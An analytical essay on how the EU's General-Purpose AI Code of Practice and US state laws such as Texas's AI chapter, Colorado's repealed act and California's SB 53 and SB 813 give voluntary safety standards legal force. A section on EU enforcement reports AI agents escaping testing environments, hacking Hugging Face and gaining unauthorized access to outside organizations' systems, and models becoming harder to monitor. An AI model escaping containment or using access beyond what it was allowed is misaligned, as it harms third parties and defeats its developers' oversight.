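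Suppose a provider fully follows either a harmonised technical standard or the Code, and criminals still use its model to shut down a power grid. If it followed the standard, the Commission has to start by presuming that it met the duties the standard covers, but if it followed the Code, the Commission could accept that it kept every commitment and still find that it did too little. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories therefore get something weaker than the "legal certainty" that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes as the benefit companies give up by not signing.

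The Commission would nevertheless find it awkward to punish a signatory that had followed the Code faithfully. On August 1, 2025, it issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of the Act's articles on general-purpose models, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. To fine such a company, the Commission would have to explain why a method it had called adequate was not enough in that case.

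No harmonised technical standard for the systemic-risk duties appears to exist yet. In a Q&A updated on July 20, 2026, the European Commission still presented the Code as the way to demonstrate compliance. Once a harmonised standard exists, it will take over the Code's role under Article 55. Article 56, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, also directs the AI Office to encourage revisions of codes in light of emerging technical standards. If the standards bodies borrow from the Code, its drafters may have written the first version of a standard with more legal force.

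Companies also had a reason to help the voluntary Code succeed. Article 56 would have let the Commission write its own common rules for the industry if no adequate code had been finished by August 2, 2025.

### What signing changes

In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it promises them "increased trust" because they are open about what they do. Providers that have not signed must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares their measures with the Code's. These providers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life because, the Commission says, it will know less about how they comply.

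A provider can sign some chapters of the Code and not others. The chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a provider that leaves one out loses the benefits for that subject only. If the AI Office revises the Code, signatories can decide whether to sign the new version.

The Commission maintains that the Code "does not impose obligations". But its Q&A also promised signatories a lenient first year, which ended on August 2, 2026. If they did not implement every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would not treat them as having broken the Code or reproach them for violating the Act. The promise about the Act would have been unnecessary if officials thought that falling short of the Code had no bearing on whether a company was breaking the law.

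Signing can also reduce a fine. The maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes adherence as a possible mitigating factor.

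This discount is much weaker than a safe harbor, because it applies only after the Commission has found a violation. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, under the Act's 3% limit. Suppose it has a 5% chance of being fined in any given year, and the Commission would cut a €100 million fine by a fifth because the company signed the Code. The discount is then worth an average of €1 million a year. (These figures are invented, apart from the 3% limit, and the Act does not specify the size of the reduction.) A steady stream of extra questions from the AI Office might well cost a company that size more in lawyers' and engineers' time, so the treatment of fines is probably a smaller incentive to sign than the lighter supervision.

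### Who signed

Most of the best-known Western developers signed the Code. In August 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic. An earlier version of the list had 28. Eight companies, none of them a leading developer, no longer appear, and one has been added. The number of signatories is a poor guide to the safety chapter's coverage, because providers without a systemic-risk model do not have to sign that chapter.

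Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed as signatories either.

Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. Providers have had to comply since August 2, 2025 for new models, and have until August 2, 2027 for models already on the market before then. A non-signatory with mostly older models may therefore not have to defend its approach for some time.

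### Official guidance about the Code

The European Commission has added several documents to the Act and the Code. The broadest, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, came out on July 18, 2025, eight days after the Code. The guidelines address who has to comply by explaining when a model counts as general-purpose, when it counts as having systemic risk, and which company counts as its provider. They are not legally binding, but the Commission says they reflect its interpretation of the Act and will guide its enforcement. According to Orrick, the final guidelines also confirmed that the Commission would focus on whether signatories follow the Code and might send other companies more requests for information.

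Signatories also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to settle questions of interpretation and help companies apply the Code consistently. Consistency helps companies that fear being treated more strictly than their competitors, but a shared interpretation can also become the expected one without any change to the Code's text.

The most detailed official document is about company management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) appeared on October 28, 2026, and is devoted to Commitment 8, which deals with who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must assign four responsibilities:

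- risk oversight, or supervising how the company manages its risks
- risk ownership, or managing the risks directly
- risk support and monitoring, or helping the risk owners and checking their work
- risk assurance, or giving senior management an independent view of whether the system works

The report analyzes the ordinary meaning, context and purpose of these provisions and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets priorities for carrying out all three of the Commitment's measures and gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

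The EU Publications Office lists the report's author as the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The report is more like a legal study than an official instruction, since it addresses a research question about how to interpret the Commitment. A company can lawfully ignore the checklist, but a compliance officer who finds it under the Commission's name will need a good reason to design something else.

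The duty has become more specific four times without any amendment to the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how they should organize their staff. The Code added a commitment on responsibility, then a measure with four roles, then examples of arrangements that it presumes to be sufficient, and now there is also a checklist. The American court in *Appalachian Power* described much the same sequence at the Environmental Protection Agency, though over a longer period.

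A checklist probably appeared for this Commitment because an official can easily find out whether a company has a risk committee and to whom it reports. It is much harder to judge whether a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is acceptable, and neither the guidelines on scope nor the report on Commitment 8 addresses that question.

The AI Office has also issued a workshop report on the qualifications of the external evaluators who test providers' models. The report records a discussion and is not binding, but its subject is important because the Code normally requires independent testing. If the AI Office settled on a list of qualifications, it would in effect be deciding who may do that testing.

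### Advice from outside the Commission

Researchers and non-profit organizations have published their own interpretations, which have no official status. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) addresses "state of the art", one of the Code's vaguest phrases. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for some of its central tasks, including testing models and working out how they could cause harm. Neither the Act nor the Code sets out how to decide which methods qualify, or who should settle a disagreement.

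Eder and her 16 co-authors argue that companies should not decide this by themselves. Since "state of the art" is supposed to go beyond what providers already accept, they conclude that a method should earn the label through scrutiny by a wider group of experts, for example through peer review or independent reproduction of its results. They propose three criteria, which would apply as follows to a new test, developed at a university, of whether a model can attack industrial networks:

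- **Availability:** Can providers actually run the test?
- **Proportionality:** Does it reveal enough about the danger to justify its cost?
- **Verifiability:** Can people outside the company check the results?

If the test met all three, the AI Office would declare it state of the art, with help where necessary from the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on the Act. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) also recommends a public register of methods that currently qualify, with restricted access to sensitive details.

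A register would make the law easier to follow, especially for a company without a large safety team. It would also give the AI Office a quick way to raise the requirements. Signatories have to agree to a revised Code, but they have already agreed to use state-of-the-art methods, so a new entry in the register could change what they must do without another signature. Providers might treat the register as a complete list and stop looking for better methods. Eder and colleagues try to prevent this by letting anyone propose a method and asking the AI Office to look for gaps. The register would still need frequent updates, since a test that challenged the best models in 2025 may be far too easy for those of late 2026.

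Other outside advice is more practical. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has built a template safety framework from the Code, and GovAI, a research organization, has made recommendations on biological risk. This saves companies effort for the reason Kaplow gave, since someone does the drafting once for everyone. If many companies use the same template, their frameworks will look alike, and a regulator will notice an unusual one even if it is just as good.

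### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated timeline), but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2 as planned. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to take specific measures. It can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further and mentioned recalls. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

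*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people just before enforcement began. The Code's drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, which would leave two to three people per provider at the upper end. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A small team has a strong incentive to use the Code, because comparing each company's methods with it takes far less time than judging them from scratch.

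The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, described them in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

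Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

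Some of these subjects, such as adequate cybersecurity, come directly from the Act's requirements. The question about external evaluators is closer to the Code than to the Act. Article 55 requires providers to test their models but does not mention outside testers, and the Act's preamble treats independent testing as one option alongside internal testing. The Code normally requires independent testing. The question therefore suggests that officials had the Code in mind when they decided what to ask. It doesn't prove that they treat the Code as binding, because the AI Office may ask about something without believing that the law demands it.

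If a company ignores one of these "simple" requests, the Commission must send another request before it can fine the company for failing to reply. Both sides therefore have an incentive to settle matters in correspondence, where outsiders will seldom learn which arguments the AI Office accepted.

### The escaped agents and the limits of the Act

Two incidents soon gave the Commission something more specific to investigate. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office requested information about both incidents after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen's October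 description of these requests closely resembles what she said in August, so the two accounts may partly concern the same letters.

The Commission later asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

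Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents got out. But Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The question also extends to Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

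The dispute shows why the difference between the Act and the Code still matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, which requires them to manage risks while they develop a model. Suppose the Commission found that a signatory had broken that commitment, but a court held that the Act did not apply to internal research. The Commission could then criticize the company but not fine it, because a fine requires a violation of the Act.

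Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open in December or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of December 6, no public decision had established what counts as enough mitigation under Article 55, and the Commission had not announced a revised Code. Its policy is to review the Code at least every two years, which suggests a first review by summer 2027.

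### Whether non-signatories have a real alternative

The case that the Code is still voluntary is strong on paper. The Act explicitly allows other adequate means of compliance, and signatories can leave when they like. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the other two, Meta declined to sign at all, and no public record shows that the Commission has punished either company for this. The Commission suggests, but does not require, that non-signatories do a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. If it did fine a non-signatory, the company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel or reduce it and is not bound by the Code or the Commission's guidelines.

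A non-signatory, by contrast, has to explain how it complies, and the Commission encourages it to do so with a gap analysis against the Code. Northmere, an invented company, refuses to release any model that would add more than €5 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks, but it has no tiers based on capabilities. Article 55 does not require such tiers, so this approach may be lawful. But Northmere's gap analysis would have to record that it lacks the tiers every signatory must have. It would then need to persuade the AI Office that its estimates of probability and damage are reliable enough to replace the tiers, even though the Code does not require signatories to put their own estimates in numbers.

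Northmere could make its task much easier by adding capability tiers. It would remain a non-signatory, but its framework would look much like everyone else's. British employers face a similar choice under an approved code, though that code has firmer backing in statute than the EU Code does.

Some of the evidence that the Code has become the standard companies are judged by is weaker than it looks. Mätzler's phrase about complying with the three chapters "another way" is a lawyer's description of what officials expect, not a quotation from the law. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes calls for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code, but it was signed by campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, not by the Commission. When the Commission checks signatories against the Code, it is holding them to a commitment they chose to make, which doesn't show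 that the Code is mandatory.

The gap analysis is better evidence, since it comes from the Commission and applies to companies that made no such promise. Together with the burden of explanation and the small staff, it makes the Code the likely starting point for judging every company. A company can realistically refuse to sign, but using a method that the Code's drafters would not recognize is much riskier, at least until the AI Office publicly accepts such a method from someone.

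## How do American laws give voluntary AI standards legal force?

American states have no equivalent of the EU Code, but several have passed AI laws that refer firms to existing voluntary documents. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Another is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization on managing AI within an organization. Fryc compares the state laws in *Incentives or Obligations* and finds that following the same document brings different legal protection in different states.

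Both documents are mainly about process. NIST groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and recommends steps such as assigning responsibility for AI risks, testing systems and recording the results. It lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. Referring to the framework in a law therefore makes a firm's duty more specific about how it should work, but doesn't set limits on what its models can do or on the probability of a disaster.

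The table lists the main routes, starting with the one that gives a firm the most protection for following an outside document.

| Law | Key words | Legal effect | What the detail concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2025 | A firm that "substantially complies" with a framework "may not be found liable" for some violations | A defense | Process |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | A risk program "must be reasonable considering" a framework | Part of the duty, plus a defense | Process |
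| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers publish their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | Developers must keep their published promises | Process and capability |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers publish how they "handle" outside standards | Much the same as in California | Process and capability |
| California's SB 813, 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit | Evidence | Process |
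| No AI statute | Guidelines are admissible, "while not conclusive" | Evidence | Whatever the guidelines cover |

### Texas: a defense for firms that find their own violations

Chapter 552 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans certain uses of AI, and most of the bans depend on intent. For example, nobody may deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for one group is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The state's attorney general enforces the chapter but must first give a firm 60 days to fix a violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the firm could have fixed but didn't, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be fixed, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

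The law protects a firm that discovers its own violation through feedback from others, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the protection for internal reviews requires the firm to substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to NIST's main framework, or with another recognized framework for managing AI risk. Summaries of the law, including Fryc's, often describe a broader defense that covers anyone who complies with NIST's framework.

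Suppose a staffing company's yearly review finds that an employee set up its hiring software to reject applicants over 60. The company has a defense if it follows the NIST profile. If it follows no framework, it has to rely on the 60 days it gets to fix the problem. If its testers had found the fault by trying to make the software misbehave, the company would have had a defense whether or not it followed a framework. A company that overlooked the problem is not protected just because it follows the profile.

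The chapter also presumes that a firm used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", unless the state shows otherwise. This presumption may have little effect, because none of the chapter's bans refers to reasonable care. The defense is also limited to suits that the attorney general brings under the chapter, so it does not cover a negligence claim by someone the software injured. With penalties this low, a large developer has little reason to adopt a framework just for the defense, but one that already uses NIST's profile gets the protection at no extra cost.

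### Colorado: a duty and a defense, both repealed

Colorado went further and made outside documents part of the duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers of these systems and the businesses that deployed them had to "use reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

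The act then spelled out this open-ended duty in detail. A business that used such a system had to assess the system's impact at least once a year and run a risk-management program. Whether the program was reasonable depended on the business's size and the system's uses, and on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. If the business did all this and followed any rules the attorney general made, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. A business that found and fixed a violation also had a complete defense if it otherwise complied with one of these frameworks.

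These provisions would probably have hardened the duty in practice. A hospital that buys software to screen job applicants cannot easily prove that it took reasonable care against discrimination, but it can show a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. The act never took effect, so this was not tested. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), an account by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reports that the governor and other leaders called for changes as soon as the act became law. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then adopted, almost word for word, a replacement from a working group the governor had set up.

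Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act's replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management program, the impact assessments and the defense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

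The new law works more like a set of rules. A business must tell people before it uses AI to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the AI's role in plain language within 30 days. On request, it must offer a review by a trained person who can overrule the software and doesn't simply defer to it. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt more detailed rules. Some terms remain open-ended. For example, a business has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

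Shook, Hardy & Bacon calls the change a move to "bright-line rules" and thinks that clearer duties make the lost defenses less important. Colorado's duty has therefore hardened into rules, as Montana's speed law did in 1999, but the new rules cover notices and reviews, whereas the old duty covered discrimination. A business could follow all the new rules and still use software that discriminates, and the state would then have to rely on its older discrimination laws.

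Other states have borrowed parts of these models in laws and bills that all concern firms' processes. Fryc describes a Montana law, SB 212, that requires businesses using AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk-management framework and to consider outside standards in writing it. A Washington State bill, HB 2157, would presume that a firm complies if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect firms from product liability suits if they built such standards into their work.

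### California and New York: promises that developers write themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must explain the company's approach to outside standards, but the company may choose which ones to follow, if any. If it publishes a commitment to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, it must keep that commitment, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

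SB 53 treats danger in a similar way. A company must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies safeguards once it has made that judgment. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several kinds of incident. Much as in the EU Code, the definition expresses probability only in words, not numbers, and the thresholds concern capability.

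New York came closer to a duty based on probability. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill did not set a probability at which a risk became unreasonable, so a court would have had to decide whether, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of such harm was too high.

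New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with language close to California's. The amended act requires developers to publish a framework but no longer bans unreasonable risk, so no court will have to decide whether a risk is unreasonable under the act.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), he asked whether regulation should depend on the computation a model needs or on "the system's actual risks". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses computation to decide which models it covers and capability to decide which ones need closer attention.

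Legislatures in both states approved a ban on unreasonable risk, but neither ban survived negotiations with the state's governor, so no American court has had to apply one to a frontier model. The wording may not have been why the bans failed, because companies also objected to the bills' costs and penalties.

An Illinois bill, SB 315, adds outside checks to California's approach. The legislature passed it in May 2026, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The bill requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and report whether the developer has substantially complied. Industry groups told California legislators that AI auditing was "virtually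 non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards. If they are right, whoever writes the first widely used audit manual will greatly influence what counts as compliance.

### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote his California bill SB 813 to have private bodies certify AI products. The attorney general would choose these bodies by judging whether their plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The plans would have to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models that act or escape on their own.

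The reward for certification would have been a complete defense if the product injured someone or damaged property, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defense would have covered the developer and anyone else who used the product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have won damages from the company or the developer.

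The analysis predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety, because a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than its certifier required. Certifiers competing for customers might also relax their requirements. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Supporters argued that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already give a company credit for meeting a good certifier's requirements. If so, the defense would matter most when the requirements were inadequate.

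CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions, which differ greatly.

| Version | Who would supply the detail | How the text described acceptable risk | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers chosen by the attorney general | "Acceptable mitigation of risk" | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | The same | Presumption that the developer used reasonable care |
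| January 2026 | Private verifiers chosen by a new state commission | Each verifier proposes a definition | None |
| June and July 2026 | The commission, through minimum and advanced standards | Appropriate given the "severity and likelihood" of harm | An audit counts as evidence (added after a July hearing) |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Auditors chosen by a state agency, using methods they propose | No definition | An audit counts as evidence |

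The May 2025 version, summarized in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), contained a presumption much weaker than the original defense. The pedestrian's family could have overcome it with evidence of carelessness, such as an engineer's ignored warning. It also protected only developers, so the company that ran the cars would have had to defend itself without it.

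By January 2026 the bill had also dropped the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a bill that instead created a commission and renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations". Each organization would have proposed measurable targets and its own definition of an acceptable level of risk.

In June SB 813 changed again. The commission itself would now write "minimum compliance standards", for checking whether an AI system met state law, and "advanced safety standards", for systems that did substantially better, and would review both at least once a year. The advanced standards had to include criteria for whether a system's risk was appropriate given the severity and likelihood of harm. This was the closest the bill came to a test based on probability.

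The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Chamber also complained that it was unclear whether the commission's standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks", adopted without the usual public procedure. The power companies in *Appalachian Power* had made a similar complaint about the EPA's guidance.

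The governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission, its two levels of standards, and the test of severity and likelihood. It also replaces the duty to review published material every year with a duty to review it "regularly", although each verification organization must still send the state an annual report.

The remaining provisions mostly set up a system for approving auditors. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Companies don't have to hire a designated auditor. Auditors may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

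Under an earlier version of the law, auditors would have assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. Under the final version, they assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without deciding how dangerous its model was.

The clause on liability did survive, so failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant but does not settle the case. The developer of the self-driving software could tell the jury about its audit, and the family could reply that the audit missed the fault that killed the pedestrian.

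It is unclear which audits count, because the agency no longer writes its own standards. It must "identify and consider" existing standards when it sets its criteria for auditors, so the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 might qualify. Without the original shield, companies have less reason to pay for an audit, though customers or insurers could still demand one.

### How courts use industry practice

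SB 813's clause on evidence is close to what courts already do in negligence cases. A person is negligent if they fail to meet the open-ended standard of reasonable care and injure someone as a result.

The duty depends partly on probability. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. If *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the resulting loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when:

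*B* < *PL*

For a precaution that only reduces the danger, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose better filters would cost an AI developer $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion cyberattack from 0.4% to 0.1%. The filters would prevent an average of $6 million in damage a year (0.003 × $2 billion), so a careful developer would buy them. If they cut the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, they would prevent an average of $2 million a year, and leaving them out would be reasonable. The answer depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points, which nobody can measure for an attack that has never happened.

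Courts seldom have such figures and often look at what others in the industry do. Fryc cites a South Carolina case about a child hurt on school playground equipment, in which the court called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative". In a case against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida accepted advisory guidelines as evidence of what reasonable care required. An injured person can use such evidence to show that a company skipped a common precaution, and a company can use it to show that it did what its competitors do.

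Industry practice does not settle the question, however. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Hand also decided. Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank one barge from each. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Hand nevertheless held the owners responsible, reasoning that radios were cheap and useful, that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

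If custom were conclusive, an industry could lower its own legal duty by not taking precautions. This is a particular concern for frontier AI, where the custom may be the practice of a few companies. If none of them tested for a certain danger, a court could still find that a reasonable developer would have.

Most states also let juries consider industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective. Complying with those standards can help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct, by showing that it acted in good faith. That argument has failed where a company met the standards but knew of a remaining danger and didn't warn people.

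Fryc concludes that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements". This is a reasonable prediction, but the rulings he cites on industry standards come from other industries. NIST's framework is also much less exact than a standard that fixes the height of a climbing frame. Two experts could easily disagree about whether an AI developer had followed it, so the framework may settle fewer cases than he expects. A court looking at customary practice among frontier developers would also find their safety policies, most of which rely on capability thresholds.

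### Who would write the detail under federal law

Federal proposals differ over who would write the detailed requirements. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write voluntary standards and license independent verification organizations. Large developers would have to hire one of these to check twice a year whether they complied and whether their own safety frameworks were adequate. Much of the detail would therefore come from developers and private auditors, and most of it would concern process.

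Later proposals would give the government a larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the regulator would have to decide what earns approval. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, which concern capability rather than probability. If Parrillo's findings about other industries hold here, developers that need the regulator's approval would find even its informal guidance very hard to ignore.

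## Would a duty based on the probability of catastrophe become a rule about capabilities?

Neither the EU nor any American state has set a numerical probability of AI catastrophe above which a developer must act. Whether a duty depends on probability therefore has to be judged by how it works. One test is to compare two models that have the same capabilities but differ in how likely they are to cause harm. If the law always treats such models the same way, the duty is in effect a rule about capabilities, even if its text mentions probability.

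### Two models with the same test scores

Imagine a law that forbids releasing a model if doing so would add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Two companies have models with identical scores on every relevant test. Analysts believe that full use of either model would raise a serious group's chance of carrying out such an attack by 5 percentage points. They estimate a 2% chance that a serious group tries in a given year.

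One company publishes its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Another company lets only vetted laboratories use its model and monitors what they do. Analysts think only one serious group in 100 would get past these controls.

| | Public weights | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a serious group tries in a given year | 2% | 2% |
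| Chance that it gets past the safeguards | 100% | 1% |
| Increase in its chance of success | 5 points | 5 points |
| Added yearly probability of an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Result under a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Result under a capability threshold of 60%, if both models score 70% | Over the line | Over the line |

Only the risk threshold separates the two models. Moving the capability threshold to 80% would allow the release of both. A more capable model can even pose less risk. A much more capable model that added 40 points, but only for vetted users, would create a yearly risk of 8 in 100,000, and its developer could legally release it. A weaker model that added 1 point and had public weights would create a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000, and releasing it would break the law.

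However, companies and lawmakers seldom use a capability threshold as a simple ban, and more often use it to trigger safeguards. If the law required vetted access for any model that scored above 60%, the company with public weights would break the law and the other would comply, just as under the risk threshold.

Telling the two kinds of duty apart in that case requires holding the safeguards fixed as well and changing only the outside world. Suppose a war raises the yearly chance of an attempt by a serious group from 2% to 30%. The vetted model now adds a risk of 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1.5 in 10,000. Its developer would have to tighten access or withdraw it under the risk threshold, but would not have to do anything new under the capability threshold, because the scores and the safeguards are the same as before.

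### Applying the test to laws and company policies

A law or policy on dangerous models has to settle whether a model needs extra safeguards, which ones it needs, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The probability of catastrophe may affect one of these decisions without affecting the others.

Company policies belong in the comparison because lawmakers built on them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such safety framework in September 2023, that 11 other companies followed, and that these documents became a foundation for the laws in the EU, California and New York. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) let the company release a model if its capabilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the matching safeguards in place. The company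 rewrote this policy in February 2026.

| | Does the model need extra safeguards? | Which ones? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
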